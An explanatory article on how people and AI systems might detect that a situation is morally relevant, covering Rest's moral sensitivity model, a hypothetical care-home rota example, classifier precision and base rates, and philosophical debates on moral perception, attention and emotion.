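# Detecting ethical salience: how AI systems could recognize that a situation is morally relevant

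## Noticing a moral issue, the step before judging it

Detecting ethical salience means recognizing that a situation raises a moral issue and picking out the facts that raise it. People and machines face this task whenever their choices affect others. A manager cutting a budget may reason well about right and wrong and still do harm because he didn't notice the fact that should have prompted that reasoning. Psychologists have studied this ability in people since the early 1980s, mostly under the name moral sensitivity. Artificial intelligence researchers, who took up the problem later, train programs to mark text that has moral content. They also test whether language models (AI systems trained to predict text and then tuned to answer questions and carry out tasks) notice a morally important detail that nobody has pointed out. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether anyone can recognize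 that something matters morally without already having judged it.

### Rest's four components

Much of the psychological work starts from a model by James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota from 1970 to 1994. When he began, psychologists who studied morality mostly studied moral judgement. Lawrence Kohlberg had described how people's reasons for calling an action right or wrong develop in stages, and researchers measured how far people had progressed through those stages. These measurements predicted conduct rather poorly. In *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, a review of the research on moral sensitivity, Jordan (2007) estimates that judgement explains about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in moral behaviour. Rest asked more broadly what has to happen in a person's mind for moral behaviour to occur, and *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete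 Moral Behavior* starts from the same question.

His answer, which he set out in a 1983 handbook chapter and again in a 1986 book, has four components:

1. Moral sensitivity: interpreting the situation, including who stands to gain or suffer and what one could do.
2. Moral judgement: working out which of the possible actions is the most justifiable.
3. Moral motivation: putting moral values ahead of competing ones, such as income or loyalty to an employer.
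4. Moral character: having the persistence, courage and practical skill to carry the action through.

Each component can fail in its own way. According to *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (Bebeau, 2008), by one of Rest's long-time collaborators, a well-meaning person can miss the problem, talk themselves into the wrong action with an elaborate argument, care more about something else, or lose the will to follow through. These failures may look identical from outside. A dentist who sells a patient an unsuitable treatment might have failed in any of the four ways, and a course in moral reasoning would mainly help with the second.

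Rest defined the first component broadly. According to Jordan, he described it as an awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of the different ways one could respond. *Behavioral Competence as a Positive Youth Development Construct* quotes a passage from Rest in which the person imagines the possible courses of action and traces how each would affect the welfare of everyone involved. Bebeau adapts the component to the professions and adds reading other people's reactions and feelings, knowing which events lead to which, and knowing the rules of one's profession well enough to tell when they apply. This first step therefore takes imagination and a fair amount of factual knowledge. Someone with excellent principles who doesn't know how a procedure can hurt a patient will fail at it.

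Rest also included feeling in the first component because he believed that no moral thought is wholly without emotion. Later researchers have kept different parts of his idea. Jordan found three definitions of moral sensitivity in use: recognizing a moral issue and responding to it emotionally, only recognizing it, and recognizing it and treating it as important. *Moral sensitivity in business* adopts the third and calls the ascription of importance crucial. The choice of definition matters in practice for anyone building a detector. A program that lists the decisive fact fourteenth out of twenty has recognized it under the second definition, but has not indicated that it matters more than the other facts.

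The numbering of the components suggests a sequence, and many authors read them that way. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, which concerns AI systems that advise doctors, describes Rest's model as a linear causal process. *Chinese insurance agents in “bad barrels”* likewise describes four distinct sequential processes. Rest himself later rejected this reading. In *Postconventional Moral Thinking* (1999), he, Darcia Narvaez, Muriel Bebeau and Stephen Thoma granted that sensitivity logically comes before judgement, but wrote that the components "do not follow each other in a set temporal order" (quoted by Jordan), because each feeds forward and back into the others. Bebeau makes the same point with an example. An intuition may prompt someone to act, the action may prompt reflection, and the reflection may bring a new observation, so a person can enter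 the process through any of the four components.

The evidence is too thin to justify confidence in either reading. Jordan notes that nobody had demonstrated a linear progression from sensitivity to judgement, and that researchers had found only a moderate relation between the two. That supports treating them as separate abilities, but it does little to show which one operates first on a given occasion.

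### A care-home rota and four possible outputs

A made-up case helps show what a machine version of the first component would have to do. The manager of a care home asks an AI assistant to cut the cost of the night rota. The assistant receives the current rota, the pay rates and several pages of notes about the residents. The notes include a passing remark, among others about laundry and visiting times, that staff must turn one resident every two hours. The manager does not mention her in the request.

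She needs turning because a person who cannot shift her own weight and lies in one position for hours can develop pressure sores, which hurt, heal slowly and may become infected. Suppose the cheapest rota replaces the carer who stays awake all night with one who sleeps on the premises and gets up when a resident rings. Nobody then turns her between bedtime and morning, but the rota still satisfies the manager's request exactly as worded.

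An assistant that handled this well could produce any of four things, and much confusion in this field comes from running them together.

| Output | What it would be for the night rota |
|---|---|
| Flag | Yes, something here is morally relevant. |
| List of morally relevant features | One resident needs turning every two hours. The night carer would lose pay. Lower costs could hold down the residents' fees. |
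| Valence of each feature | The turning and the lost pay count against the sleeping shift. The lower fees count for it. |
| Verdict | The home should not adopt the sleeping shift unless someone else does the turning. |

A flag is only a yes or no, so it can be right by luck. A program that flagged every document containing the words "care home" would flag this one, and so would a program that detected the carer's lost pay but missed the resident. If only the flag is scored, both count as successes. The list is harder to get right by accident because the system has to name particular facts.

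A feature has a valence, meaning that it counts for or against an action, only in relation to a proposed action. The resident's need counts against the sleeping shift and in favour of keeping a carer awake. Reaching a verdict also requires weighing the features against one another. Two people could agree on every feature in the list and its valence, and still disagree about whether a smaller saving with a shorter waking shift would be acceptable.

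The flag and the list belong to Rest's first component, sensitivity, and the verdict belongs to his second, judgement. Valence is harder to place, because Rest had the sensitive person trace how each action would affect everyone's welfare, and someone who has traced the path from the sleeping shift to an open wound already knows which way that fact counts. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* defines sensitivity more narrowly, as the initial recognition that a situation contains morally relevant features, and excludes all evaluation of what would be appropriate. Philosophers have argued at length over whether even a flag presupposes some judgement.

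If the components of Rest's model interact, as the 1999 book describes, a detector should probably examine the assistant's plan as well as the manager's request, and perhaps examine the plan again after each revision. A designer who reads Rest as describing a sequence would run the detector only once, on the request and the notes, before the assistant begins to plan. At that stage, the line about turning looks like routine scheduling information. The harm becomes apparent only when there is a draft rota with nobody awake at two in the morning.

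### Relevance and salience

The resident's need is morally relevant because it bears on what the home ought to do, whether or not anyone reads the notes. Whether it is morally salient depends on the observer. The need is salient to a night nurse who sees the word "turned" and stops, but it may not be salient at all to an accountant reading the same page. An observer can also make the opposite mistake, when something stands out as a moral matter but has no bearing on the choice.

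Jordan opens her review with a case in which a moral issue became less salient to someone while remaining just as relevant. In the 1970s Ford sold a small car, the Pinto, with a fuel tank that could rupture and set the car alight when another vehicle struck it from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. A recall coordinator at the company went through the reports, which included detailed photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that when he started the job, concern for people's safety would wake him at night, but that this concern gradually faded until thinking about lives became a dispassionate process.

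Jordan presents this as a failure to recognize a moral issue. But the coordinator had the photographs in front of him, and he may well have seen the moral question and given it too little weight. He lacked moral sensitivity under the definition that includes importance, but it is hard to tell whether he lacked it under the definition that covers only recognition.

Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, use schemas to explain why some facts stand out and others don't. Schemas are general knowledge structures that people build up from repeated experience. They direct attention toward some new information and fill in what is missing or ambiguous. *Moral sensitivity in business* reports a finding by Jordan that fits this account. She gave managers and academics short, ambiguous written scenarios that contained both moral and business issues. Compared with the academics,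 the managers were less likely to detect the moral issues than the business ones. She suggested that managers have so much practice with matters such as profitability that their business schemas come to mind more readily. A request to cut costs might similarly bias a language model's reading of the care-home notes, but establishing that would take experiments on language models.

### Classifiers, and how to score them

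A program that produces flags is a kind of classifier, which assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, classifies each email as spam or not spam. Most classifiers first compute a score for how likely an item is to belong to a category, then compare the score with a threshold the designer has chosen. Here the item might be a request to an assistant, and the categories would be "morally relevant" and "not morally relevant".

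Three quantities describe how well such a detector does its job:

- **Recall** is the share of truly relevant cases that the detector flags. If 100 requests are relevant and it flags 90 of them, recall is 90 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly relevant. If it flags 120 requests and 90 of those are relevant, precision is 75 percent.
- The **base rate** is how common relevant cases are in the material that the detector screens. It describes the material and not the detector.

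Lowering the threshold yields more flags, which can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. The base rate has a less obvious effect. Write *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of irrelevant cases that the detector wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 1 percent of 10,000 requests are morally relevant, a detector with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate will flag 90 of the 100 relevant requests and 495 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones. Its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. If 20 percent of the requests were relevant, the same detector's precision would be about 82 percent. To reach even 50 percent precision on the first batch, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below 1 percent with no loss of recall. Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples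 are moral is therefore of very little use for predicting performance on ordinary office work.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right, is an even worse guide. On the batch with a 1 percent base rate, a program that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate but has zero recall.

The base rate also depends on how moral relevance is defined. If any effect on anybody's welfare makes a request morally relevant, nearly every rota, budget and delivery plan qualifies. A program that always answers yes would then have near-perfect recall and precision, but its flag would provide no information. The scores are therefore meaningful only if the definition is narrow enough to leave a fair number of cases on each side.

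### What a flag can set off

Most requests to an assistant do not call for moral deliberation, and an assistant that deliberated over all of them would be slow and tiresome to use. Flagging the morally relevant requests lets the system deliberate only on those. A flag can trigger longer reasoning before the assistant answers, a question to the user, or human review.

How precise a detector needs to be depends on what happens after it flags a request. With the figures above, if a flag only makes the assistant reason for longer, some computing time is wasted on 495 harmless requests, which may be acceptable for catching 90 that matter. If every flag goes to a human reviewer, that person reads between five and six harmless requests for each relevant one, and may well start to skim. Similarly, if flags lead to needless questions, users learn to click past them.

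Missed cases cause a different problem. The ten relevant requests that the detector misses get no extra reasoning, no question and no reviewer, however good the assistant's moral judgement might have been if it had been used. If the night rota is among those ten, the manager receives a tidy, cheaper schedule and no hint of a problem. If the detector does flag the rota, a bare yes is enough to start more reasoning or bring in a reviewer, but not to ask the manager anything useful. For that, the assistant needs to know the specific feature that matters, which here is that one resident needs turning every two hours. It could then ask who will do this on the new rota.

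## Philosophical accounts of how people see what matters morally

Noticing the resident who needs turning is different from reasoning well about her afterwards. Philosophers who write about this kind of noticing often begin with an example Lawrence Blum published in the early 1990s, which *Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) quotes. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train with no free seats. A woman in her thirties is standing near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John knows she is there but pays her no particular attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Blum holds that this difference is morally significant, whatever either of them goes on to do.

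Both passengers see the woman, but her discomfort is salient only to Joan, so John never applies any principles he holds about giving up his seat.

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch describes a woman, M, who thinks her daughter-in-law, D, is vulgar and juvenile. M comes to suspect that her own bias is to blame, looks again, and finds D refreshingly simple. Murdoch called this kind of looking "attention", a term she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. She used it to mean a just and loving regard directed away from oneself and toward what is really there.

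Unlike John, who missed a fact, M knew the facts about D all along but saw them unfairly. Murdoch doubted that anyone can separate the facts from how they are seen, because people perceive one another through concepts such as "vulgar" that both describe and evaluate. If she was right, recognizing what matters involves evaluation from the start, and nobody could give a machine a neutral list of facts and ask it to mark the moral ones, because whoever wrote the list would already have evaluated things in choosing the words. For example, a care-home worker who writes that a resident is "demanding" is judging the resident as well as describing them.

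Most philosophers in the recent debate separate moral properties, such as cruelty, from the nonmoral facts that give rise to them. They disagree about which of the two Joan detects, and about whether she detects it through her senses, her attention or her feelings.

### Perceiving the wrongness itself

Robert Audi distinguishes seeing a deed that is wrong from seeing its wrongness. A dog that watches a stabbing sees a deed that is wrong, but it doesn't see the wrongness. In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) argues that human beings can see the wrongness too. Suppose relief workers are giving one box of food to each family in a line, and they give a larger box to a family that is smaller than the rest. An onlooker sees this and feels a sense of injustice. Audi holds that this sense merges with her view of the boxes and that she does not infer it from what she sees.

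Audi calls injustice perceptible but not perceptual, meaning that one sees it by seeing the facts that make a distribution unjust. He does not think it has a look in the way that red does. This lets him answer the objection that injustice can't cause an experience because it reflects no light. When he recognizes a friend at an airport, her colour and shape cause his experience, and he still perceives her.

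Other philosophers, including Andrew Cullison and Preston Werner, make the bolder claim that moral properties are part of what we perceive, along with colour and shape. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, compares this to the way a tree simply looks like a Scots pine to a skilled forester. A morally skilled person would likewise see an action as cruel.

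Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, argues against the bolder claim. He borrows Gilbert Harman's case of young hoodlums setting fire to a cat and imagines two witnesses. Norma feels revulsion, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex can't feel empathy, but he can tell from the cat's behaviour that it is in distress, and he has learned the relevant moral norms, so he infers that the act is bad. Werner has argued from a similar pair that the best explanation of the difference is that badness is part of what the first witness perceives.

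Väyrynen thinks a simpler explanation is enough. When Norma sees the burning cat, her background moral beliefs and training lead her to think immediately, without conscious steps, that this is bad, and revulsion quickly follows. He compares her to a physicist who looks at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and "just sees" that a proton has gone by. Trained judgement adequately explains the physicist's immediate and reliable reaction, so the reaction gives us no reason to think that protons figure in her visual experience.

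He adds that people also react morally to things that are not in front of them. A street child's poverty can strike someone as bad in a photograph, and so can a hit-and-run that they only imagine or hear described. One general capacity that takes input from perception, imagination and belief covers all these cases, whereas a specifically perceptual capacity would need a second capacity to handle those it leaves out.

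His most interesting evidence is how people check their own impressions. Someone who doubts that one line is longer than another measures them. Someone who can't help experiencing an action as wrong, but has doubts, usually imagines it from another point of view or looks for a relevant fact they may have overlooked. This is how people check a step in their thinking, but not usually how they check their eyesight.

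Audi had already answered an earlier version of this criticism, which Väyrynen put to him at a symposium in 2014. He grants that people may need background beliefs to possess moral concepts, but says it doesn't follow that each moral perception rests on those beliefs as evidence. He also points out that we see that a man is furious by seeing his red face and hearing him scream, and we don't usually call that an inference.

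In *Moral Perception*, a review of Audi's 2013 book, Kauppinen argues that the comparison with anger is weak. A red face manifests anger, whereas causing an animal pain makes the act wrong rather than manifesting its wrongness. In general, one can't perceive something by perceiving what it depends on. For example, a scan of a man's brain doesn't let anyone see his anger. Audi replies in a 2015 paper that there is no good reason to restrict perception to things we know by their effects, if their causes or grounds are just as reliable a guide. His reply defends the possibility of moral perception, but it doesn't show that Norma's case requires it, and Väyrynen's explanation uses only mental processes that everyone already accepts.

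On either view, though, what Norma detects is already moral. She may be making a judgement so practised that it feels like seeing, as Väyrynen argues, but even if the bolder claim is right, a judgement may still have come first. In *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, Werner (2019) distinguishes "impure" moral perception, in which a person's earlier moral beliefs shape the experience, from "pure" moral perception, in which they play no part. Only the pure kind would let people recognise something as moral without prior moral beliefs, and Werner does not try to settle whether it occurs.

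Werner also accepts an argument by Elijah Chudnoff that limits what people can perceive. Joan may perceive the woman's discomfort, but whether she should offer her seat also depends on a duty to help others that nothing else in the situation defeats, and she can't see that duty in the subway car. Werner concludes that people can probably perceive that something is bad, or that it counts against an act, but not what they ought to do all things considered. In the night rota example, this would mean perceiving that the resident's need counts against the sleeping shift, but not whether the shift is wrong overall.

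A machine with this ability would have to get from raw input, such as pixels or sentences, to a moral property such as "cruel" or "unjust". A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled "cruel" does something similar. But if Audi is right that moral perception includes a felt sense of wrongness, a classifier without feelings would lack the ability even though it produced the output. Väyrynen's explanation requires less of a machine, which would need only a way to extract ordinary facts, some stored moral beliefs, and a practised step from one to the other. The machine could even work as Alex does, slowly and without revulsion, and still reach the right answer about the cat. Väyrynen's explanation also gives no special place to sight, so it suits systems that read, such as the care-home assistant, which has only a line about the resident in the notes.

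### Attending to the facts that make a moral difference

Vance and Werner think moral sensitivity can be explained without claiming that people experience moral properties. They propose that people's attention tends to go to morally relevant features, which they call "moral difference-makers". These are usually nonmoral facts. If an act is wrong partly because it hurts someone, the victim's wince of pain is such a fact, and a person can attend to the wince without perceiving any wrongness. On this account, Joan detects the woman's discomfort but no moral property.

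Their definition requires that attention tend to track morally relevant features and that changes in attention be able to change what people judge and decide. Vance and Werner cite laboratory studies, many of them based on eye-tracking, in support of both requirements. Toribio Mateas (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, argues that the evidence mostly reflects cognitive rather than perceptual processes. That would matter a good deal to a theory of perception, but less to anyone building a detector, who needs the right facts to be picked out, whichever kind of process does so.

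Vance and Werner use attention to explain three abilities of a morally good person:

- **Noticing**, which they call Saliency. Joan picks up on the discomfort and John doesn't.
- **Accuracy.** Joan is also less likely to be wrong about whether someone is suffering, because she is alert to subtle cues such as a fleeting facial expression.
- **Framing.** She can tell that a situation is a moral one at all, before she applies any moral theory to it.

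Noticing follows almost directly from the account, since the difference in Blum's example is one of attention. For accuracy, Vance and Werner rely on indirect evidence, such as a finding that people who cheated on a visual task had looked less at the dots that would have shown them the correct answer. Hutton's argument is better. In a standard experiment, an arrow draws people's attention toward or away from the place on a screen where a target will appear. They report the target's features more accurately when the arrow pointed to it. For the same reason, someone who attends to the woman's face should make fewer mistakes about how she feels.

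Framing bears most directly on whether recognition requires judgement. Attention is selective, so some facts are already prominent and others in the background by the time a person starts to reason. Vance and Werner say that this can happen without any general moral theory. But they allow that moral concepts may guide attention, and that a person's moral judgements may shape their perceptual habits over time. Joan may therefore make no judgement on the train, yet be alert because of many judgements she made earlier or that her parents made for her.

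This account comes closest to recognition without judgement, because Joan need not think of the discomfort as a moral matter. But calling her attention good and John's poor requires an independent view of which facts are morally relevant, which Vance and Werner deliberately leave to moral theory. For a machine, that view would have to come from the designer or the people who label its training data.

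The machine would need to rank the facts in its input by relevance, and the ranking would have to affect what it did next. An assistant that put the resident's need at the top of a list and then ignored it when drafting the rota would satisfy the first half of Vance and Werner's definition but not the second. A designer could not simply list the facts to rank highly, because, as Vance and Werner point out, almost any perceptible feature can matter in the right context. The redness of a traffic light, for example, is rarely morally relevant, but it is when a driver has just run the light and hit a pedestrian.

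Language models have a component called attention, which controls how much each part of a text influences the processing of the other parts. Sharing a name with the attention that philosophers describe does not show that a model is morally sensitive. Researchers would have to test by experiment whether it gives weight to the right facts.

### Tolstoy at the execution

Hutton accepts that attention explains all three abilities, but denies that it can do everything else philosophers have wanted moral perception to do. One reason is that much of what is morally relevant can't be perceived. A listener can attend closely to a remark containing a racist dog whistle and still miss the insult, unless she knows something about social relations and how the phrase came to be used.

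His first main objection is that attention alone doesn't explain moral knowledge. If Joan attends perfectly to the woman's discomfort, she knows a nonmoral fact. Apart from a few trivial cases, no valid argument leads from purely nonmoral premises to a moral conclusion, so Joan needs some further capacity to get from "she is uncomfortable" to "I ought to do something".

This is a serious gap in a theory of moral knowledge, but a detector can work despite some of it. A system could learn to flag the kinds of facts that people have found morally relevant, much as a smoke alarm responds to particles without understanding that fires are dangerous. Its flags would be as good as the human judgements behind them. But the system would have no grounds of its own for disagreeing with those judgements, which is where Hutton's second objection applies.

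That objection concerns changes of moral view. In *A Confession*, Leo Tolstoy recalls that as a young man he believed in progress and thought that it sometimes justified capital punishment. Then, at an execution in Paris, he saw the heads part from the bodies and heard them thump into the box. He understood, "not just with my intellect but with my whole being", that no theory of progress could justify it, and he gave up the theory.

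Hutton argues that attention to nonmoral facts can't account for this. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads and that a falling head makes a noise. A friend who reminded him of these facts in a debate about progress would not have made a convincing objection. If the execution had only made the facts more vivid, he should have applied his existing theory and kept approving. Hutton concludes that the experience must have included something with moral content.

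One could object that Tolstoy presumably already believed, before he went to Paris, that killing people is terrible, and that the sight may have changed how much that belief weighed against the other. He also wrote the account years later, as the story of a conversion. Hutton notes that some philosophers would deny that such conversions are possible unless old moral beliefs, applied to new observations, can explain them, and he calls that denial ad hoc. The objection about Tolstoy doesn't depend on that denial, since it accepts that his view changed and traces the change to beliefs he already held. But the change in weight still needs explaining, and attention to the thump of a head doesn't obviously explain it.

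### Emotion as the detector

Hutton proposes that morally good people tend to respond to morally significant things with fitting emotions. Anger fits an offence, for example, and guilt fits a wrong for which one is to blame. Such a person detects the moral status of an act or situation by feeling something about it. Kauppinen had similarly remarked that Audi's "phenomenal sense of wrongdoing" sounds a lot like a feeling.

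Emotions have some advantages as a way of seeing what matters morally. They draw on memory, imagination and background knowledge as well as the senses, so the listener who knows the history of the dog whistle can be angry at it. They can also conflict with a person's beliefs. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn sincerely thinks it is his duty to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he feels unbearably guilty at the thought of doing so. On Hutton's reading, Tolstoy felt horror at the execution, came to believe on the basis of that horror that it was wrong, and then revised his other beliefs to fit.

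Hutton thinks emotion also explains the patterns of attention that Vance and Werner describe. An initial emotional response draws a person's attention to its object and keeps it there. As the person notices more detail, the emotion grows, fades or changes. For example, someone begins to feel angry at a remark, notices the speaker's wry smile, realizes the remark was friendly teasing, and calms down.

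But something has to trigger the first twinge. In a note, Hutton says that it presumably depends on monitoring the surroundings, before attention, for potentially important things. That monitoring must already distinguish remarks worth bristling at from other remarks. His account therefore explains little about how detection begins, though it explains a good deal about what happens afterward.

Emotions can also be misplaced. Hutton acknowledges that some people learn to feel hostility toward others with unusual but harmless sexual preferences. Väyrynen mentions a person who still feels disgust at homosexual affection long after concluding that nothing is wrong with it. Like Huck's guilt, that disgust persists despite the person's considered beliefs, and people can't tell from the feelings alone which to trust. Hutton argues that people can learn to spot signs that an emotion is misplaced.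 If they discard most of their misplaced emotions, the moral beliefs they keep can be reliable even when their emotions are not especially so. Similarly, a detector's first stage can have mediocre precision if a second stage removes most of the false alarms.

A machine modelled on this account would need an equivalent of the first response, a quick appraisal of the whole situation that draws on background knowledge. The appraisal would have to keep the system working on whatever triggered it until the assessment settled. It would also have to be able to conflict with the system's stated principles, or the system could never do what Tolstoy did. Whether the machine would have to feel anything is unclear. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler imagines AI systems that reliably extract the morally relevant features of a situation without conscious experience or felt emotions.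 She supposes this for the sake of argument and does not show how to build one. If such a system is possible, the emotion account describes how humans detect what matters but does not set a requirement for every detector.

### Graff's case against artificial moral sensitivity

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) argues that machines are unlikely to fully acquire moral sensitivity, which he defines as the skill of recognizing which features of a situation are morally relevant and in what way. Drawing on Aristotelian philosophers such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, he argues that no finite set of rules can capture this skill. He describes it as a practical skill, like improvising jazz, and compares it to perception because a good person often recognizes a relevant feature directly, without a chain of reasoning.

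He first considers machines that follow rules of the form "if features F₁ to Fₙ are present, do A". His example is a healthcare robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. When the man refuses, the robot must decide whether to tell his family. The right choice depends on whether he can make rational decisions and on how his family treats him, and families can be overbearing in endless ways. The designer might write a rule about families who are "appropriately concerned", but the robot would then need rules for recognizing appropriate concern in a tone of voice or the frequency of visits, and those rules wouldn't cover every case either.

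Machines that learn from examples avoid this difficulty. Graff mentions that Marcello Guarini trained an early neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and that it extended them to new cases with some accuracy. But any finite set of examples can be extended in many ways. Graff argues that people mostly extend them in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life. A neural network shares neither. Suppose the robot's patient must avoid gluten, and the robot learns from examples to stop him ordering bread. When gluten-free bread comes onto the market, the robot may stop him buying that too, because it learned to recognize bread by its shape without learning that the rule is meant to keep him from eating gluten.

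More training data would not fully reassure Graff. He thinks programmers can represent an image or a conversation to a network fairly completely, but not a moral situation, which may depend on sounds, gestures and years of shared memories. Society also changes, so new cases will keep falling outside the training set. He concedes that a learning machine might do as well as a good person, but objects that nobody could know this in advance, because the usual signs of moral understanding are missing. He says we can explain to a person why she was wrong and see whether she understands, but we can only retrain a network.

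Some of this applies less well to language models than to the classifiers Graff mainly has in mind. A user can tell a language model in plain words why its plan is wrong, ask it to consider the resident's side, and get a revised plan. The revision may not show understanding or carry over to the next case, so a weaker form of his doubt remains. When an assistant's whole task consists of a written request and some notes, his contrast between moral situations and text largely does not apply, although the notes can still leave out what matters.

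His argument also concerns more than detection, since he asks whether a machine can reliably do the right thing. Much of the difficulty with the robot is deciding how the family's behaviour bears on the choice. A detector could flag the refusal, identify the family relationship as morally relevant, and leave the decision to a nurse. It would still have the gluten-free bread problem, because a system that has learned surface patterns will miss relevant features that appear in an unfamiliar form.

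*Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* responds to the biological part of Graff's case by examining which bodily processes moral sensitivity might depend on, including hormones, metabolism and the sensing of one's own internal state. It also examines how plausible the proposed computational substitutes for these processes are. Graff himself questions whether AI systems as currently developed can carefully weigh values, norms and interests, according to *PhD defence Joris Graff*, Utrecht University's announcement of his doctoral thesis defence in March 2026.

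He does allow for machines in narrow public domains where decisions ought to be impersonal and designers can list in advance nearly everything that matters. His main candidate is disaster triage, in which medical staff share out scarce resources among many patients, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. Not every public task qualifies. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly over innocent administrative errors. Several parliamentarians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on general checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to consider individual cases.

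## Deciding what counts as morally relevant, and whether that is already a judgement

Vance and Werner say that Joan attends to the right fact on the train, but they leave the question of which facts are the right ones to moral theory. Anyone building a detector has to answer that question, at least roughly, before starting.

The word "moral" is part of the difficulty because, as the philosopher William Frankena pointed out, it can mean the opposite of "immoral" or the opposite of "non-moral". A detector only has to separate moral matters from non-moral ones, such as questions of taste or etiquette, but even that is hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, philosophers began a sustained effort to draw this line in the early 1950s and were still far from agreement decades later. Some proposed that moral rules apply to everyone in similar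 circumstances, and others that moral rules override all other rules or that neighbours reproach people who break them, but every proposal had capable critics.

### Four criteria a builder could use

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel turned some of these proposals into an experiment. A child hears a short story in which one pupil pushes another off a swing, or a pupil comes to school in pyjamas. The experimenter asks whether this is wrong and, if the child says yes, whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country. Turiel classed the judgement as moral if the answer stayed yes, and as conventional if it depended on the local rule. By age four, most children treated the two kinds of story differently, and they usually said the pushing was wrong because of the harm.

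A builder could adapt this by asking whether each fact in the care-home notes would still matter if the people in charge said it didn't. A house rule that new rotas go up on Fridays would fail the test. The resident's need would pass, since a manager's permission doesn't prevent a pressure sore. But Turiel's own procedure starts with the question of whether the act is wrong, so it sorts judgements that people have already made, whereas a detector has to work before anyone has made a judgement.

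Researchers also dispute what the test picks out. Richard Shweder and colleagues interviewed orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, who considered it a serious and apparently moral offence for a son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and colleagues replied that these people believed the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation, so they did see a harm. Jonathan Haidt then wrote stories about acts meant to be harmless, such as a family eating its dead pet dog, and asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt. People in the poorer Brazilian city of Recife were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences, and social class made a larger difference than city. Haidt's questions differed from Turiel's, which weakens the comparison. Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's,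 and participants still gave the "moral" pattern of answers about many acts they considered harmless.

Other researchers replaced the playground incidents with whipping, slavery and rape, and got answers that differed sharply from Turiel's pattern, though critics have challenged their methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as an open question whether the test identifies moral judgements at all. The funeral case is probably the most instructive for a builder, because it shows that what people see as harm depends on what else they believe. A detector with no information on the belief about the father's soul would not flag the haircut or the chicken as morally relevant.

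The philosopher Bernard Gert offers something closer to a checklist in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*. He sets out ten moral rules. Five forbid causing death, pain, disability, loss of freedom or loss of pleasure. The others forbid deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty. Gert then gives ten questions to ask about any violation of a rule, and the answers are the violation's morally relevant features. The questions appear below in shortened form, with answers for the night rota.

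| Gert's question | The sleeping shift |
|---|---|
| Which moral rule does the act violate? | "Do your duty", and perhaps "Do not cause pain" |
| Which harms does it cause, avoid or prevent? | It makes a painful sore likely |
| What does the person harmed believe and want? | Unknown; the notes don't record her wishes |
| Does one party have special duties to the other? | Yes, the home has taken on her care |
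| Which goods does the act gain? | Lower costs, and possibly lower fees |
| Does it prevent someone from violating a rule? | No |
| Does it punish someone for violating a rule? | No |
| Are there morally better alternatives? | Possibly a shorter waking shift |
| Is the violation intentional, or does the person only know about it? | At most the manager knows |
| Is it an emergency? | No |

A checklist like this directs a system to look for facts it would overlook under a vaguer instruction, such as whether anybody has asked the resident what she wants. But it has limits as a detector. Gert wrote it to help people decide whether to allow a violation, so whoever uses it must already have noticed that an act breaks a rule. Answering the question about better alternatives requires a moral comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) also points out that the distinction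 between intending a harm and merely knowing about it matters only to people who accept the disputed doctrine of double effect. Someone who rejects that doctrine would remove the question about this distinction from the list.

Psychologists have proposed broader criteria, based on what people treat as moral. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As *Moral conformity in a digital world* explains, liberals and conservatives both object to kicking a dog because both value care, but conservatives object more to burning a flag because they put more weight on loyalty. A detector based on this theory would flag features of the care-home request that Gert's list doesn't mention. Replacing a carer who has worked nights there for years might count under loyalty, and the manager's instruction to cut costs might count under authority. The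 evidence for exactly five domains is mixed, according to *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, although people do seem to distinguish between norms about harm, fairness and loyalty.

The rival psychological account reduces these concerns to harm. Gray and Pratt (2025), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, argue that moral judgements everywhere share a concern with perceived harm, and that culture affects what people perceive as harmful. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, written by supporters of the harm account, describes the truth and usefulness of moral foundations theory as far overstated. Supporters define a moral situation as one with "an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient". *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* quotes this definition and objects that people sort things into categories too flexibly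 for a fixed definition to capture. In the care-home case, a detector that looked for somebody who means to do damage would miss the rota, because the manager only means to save money.

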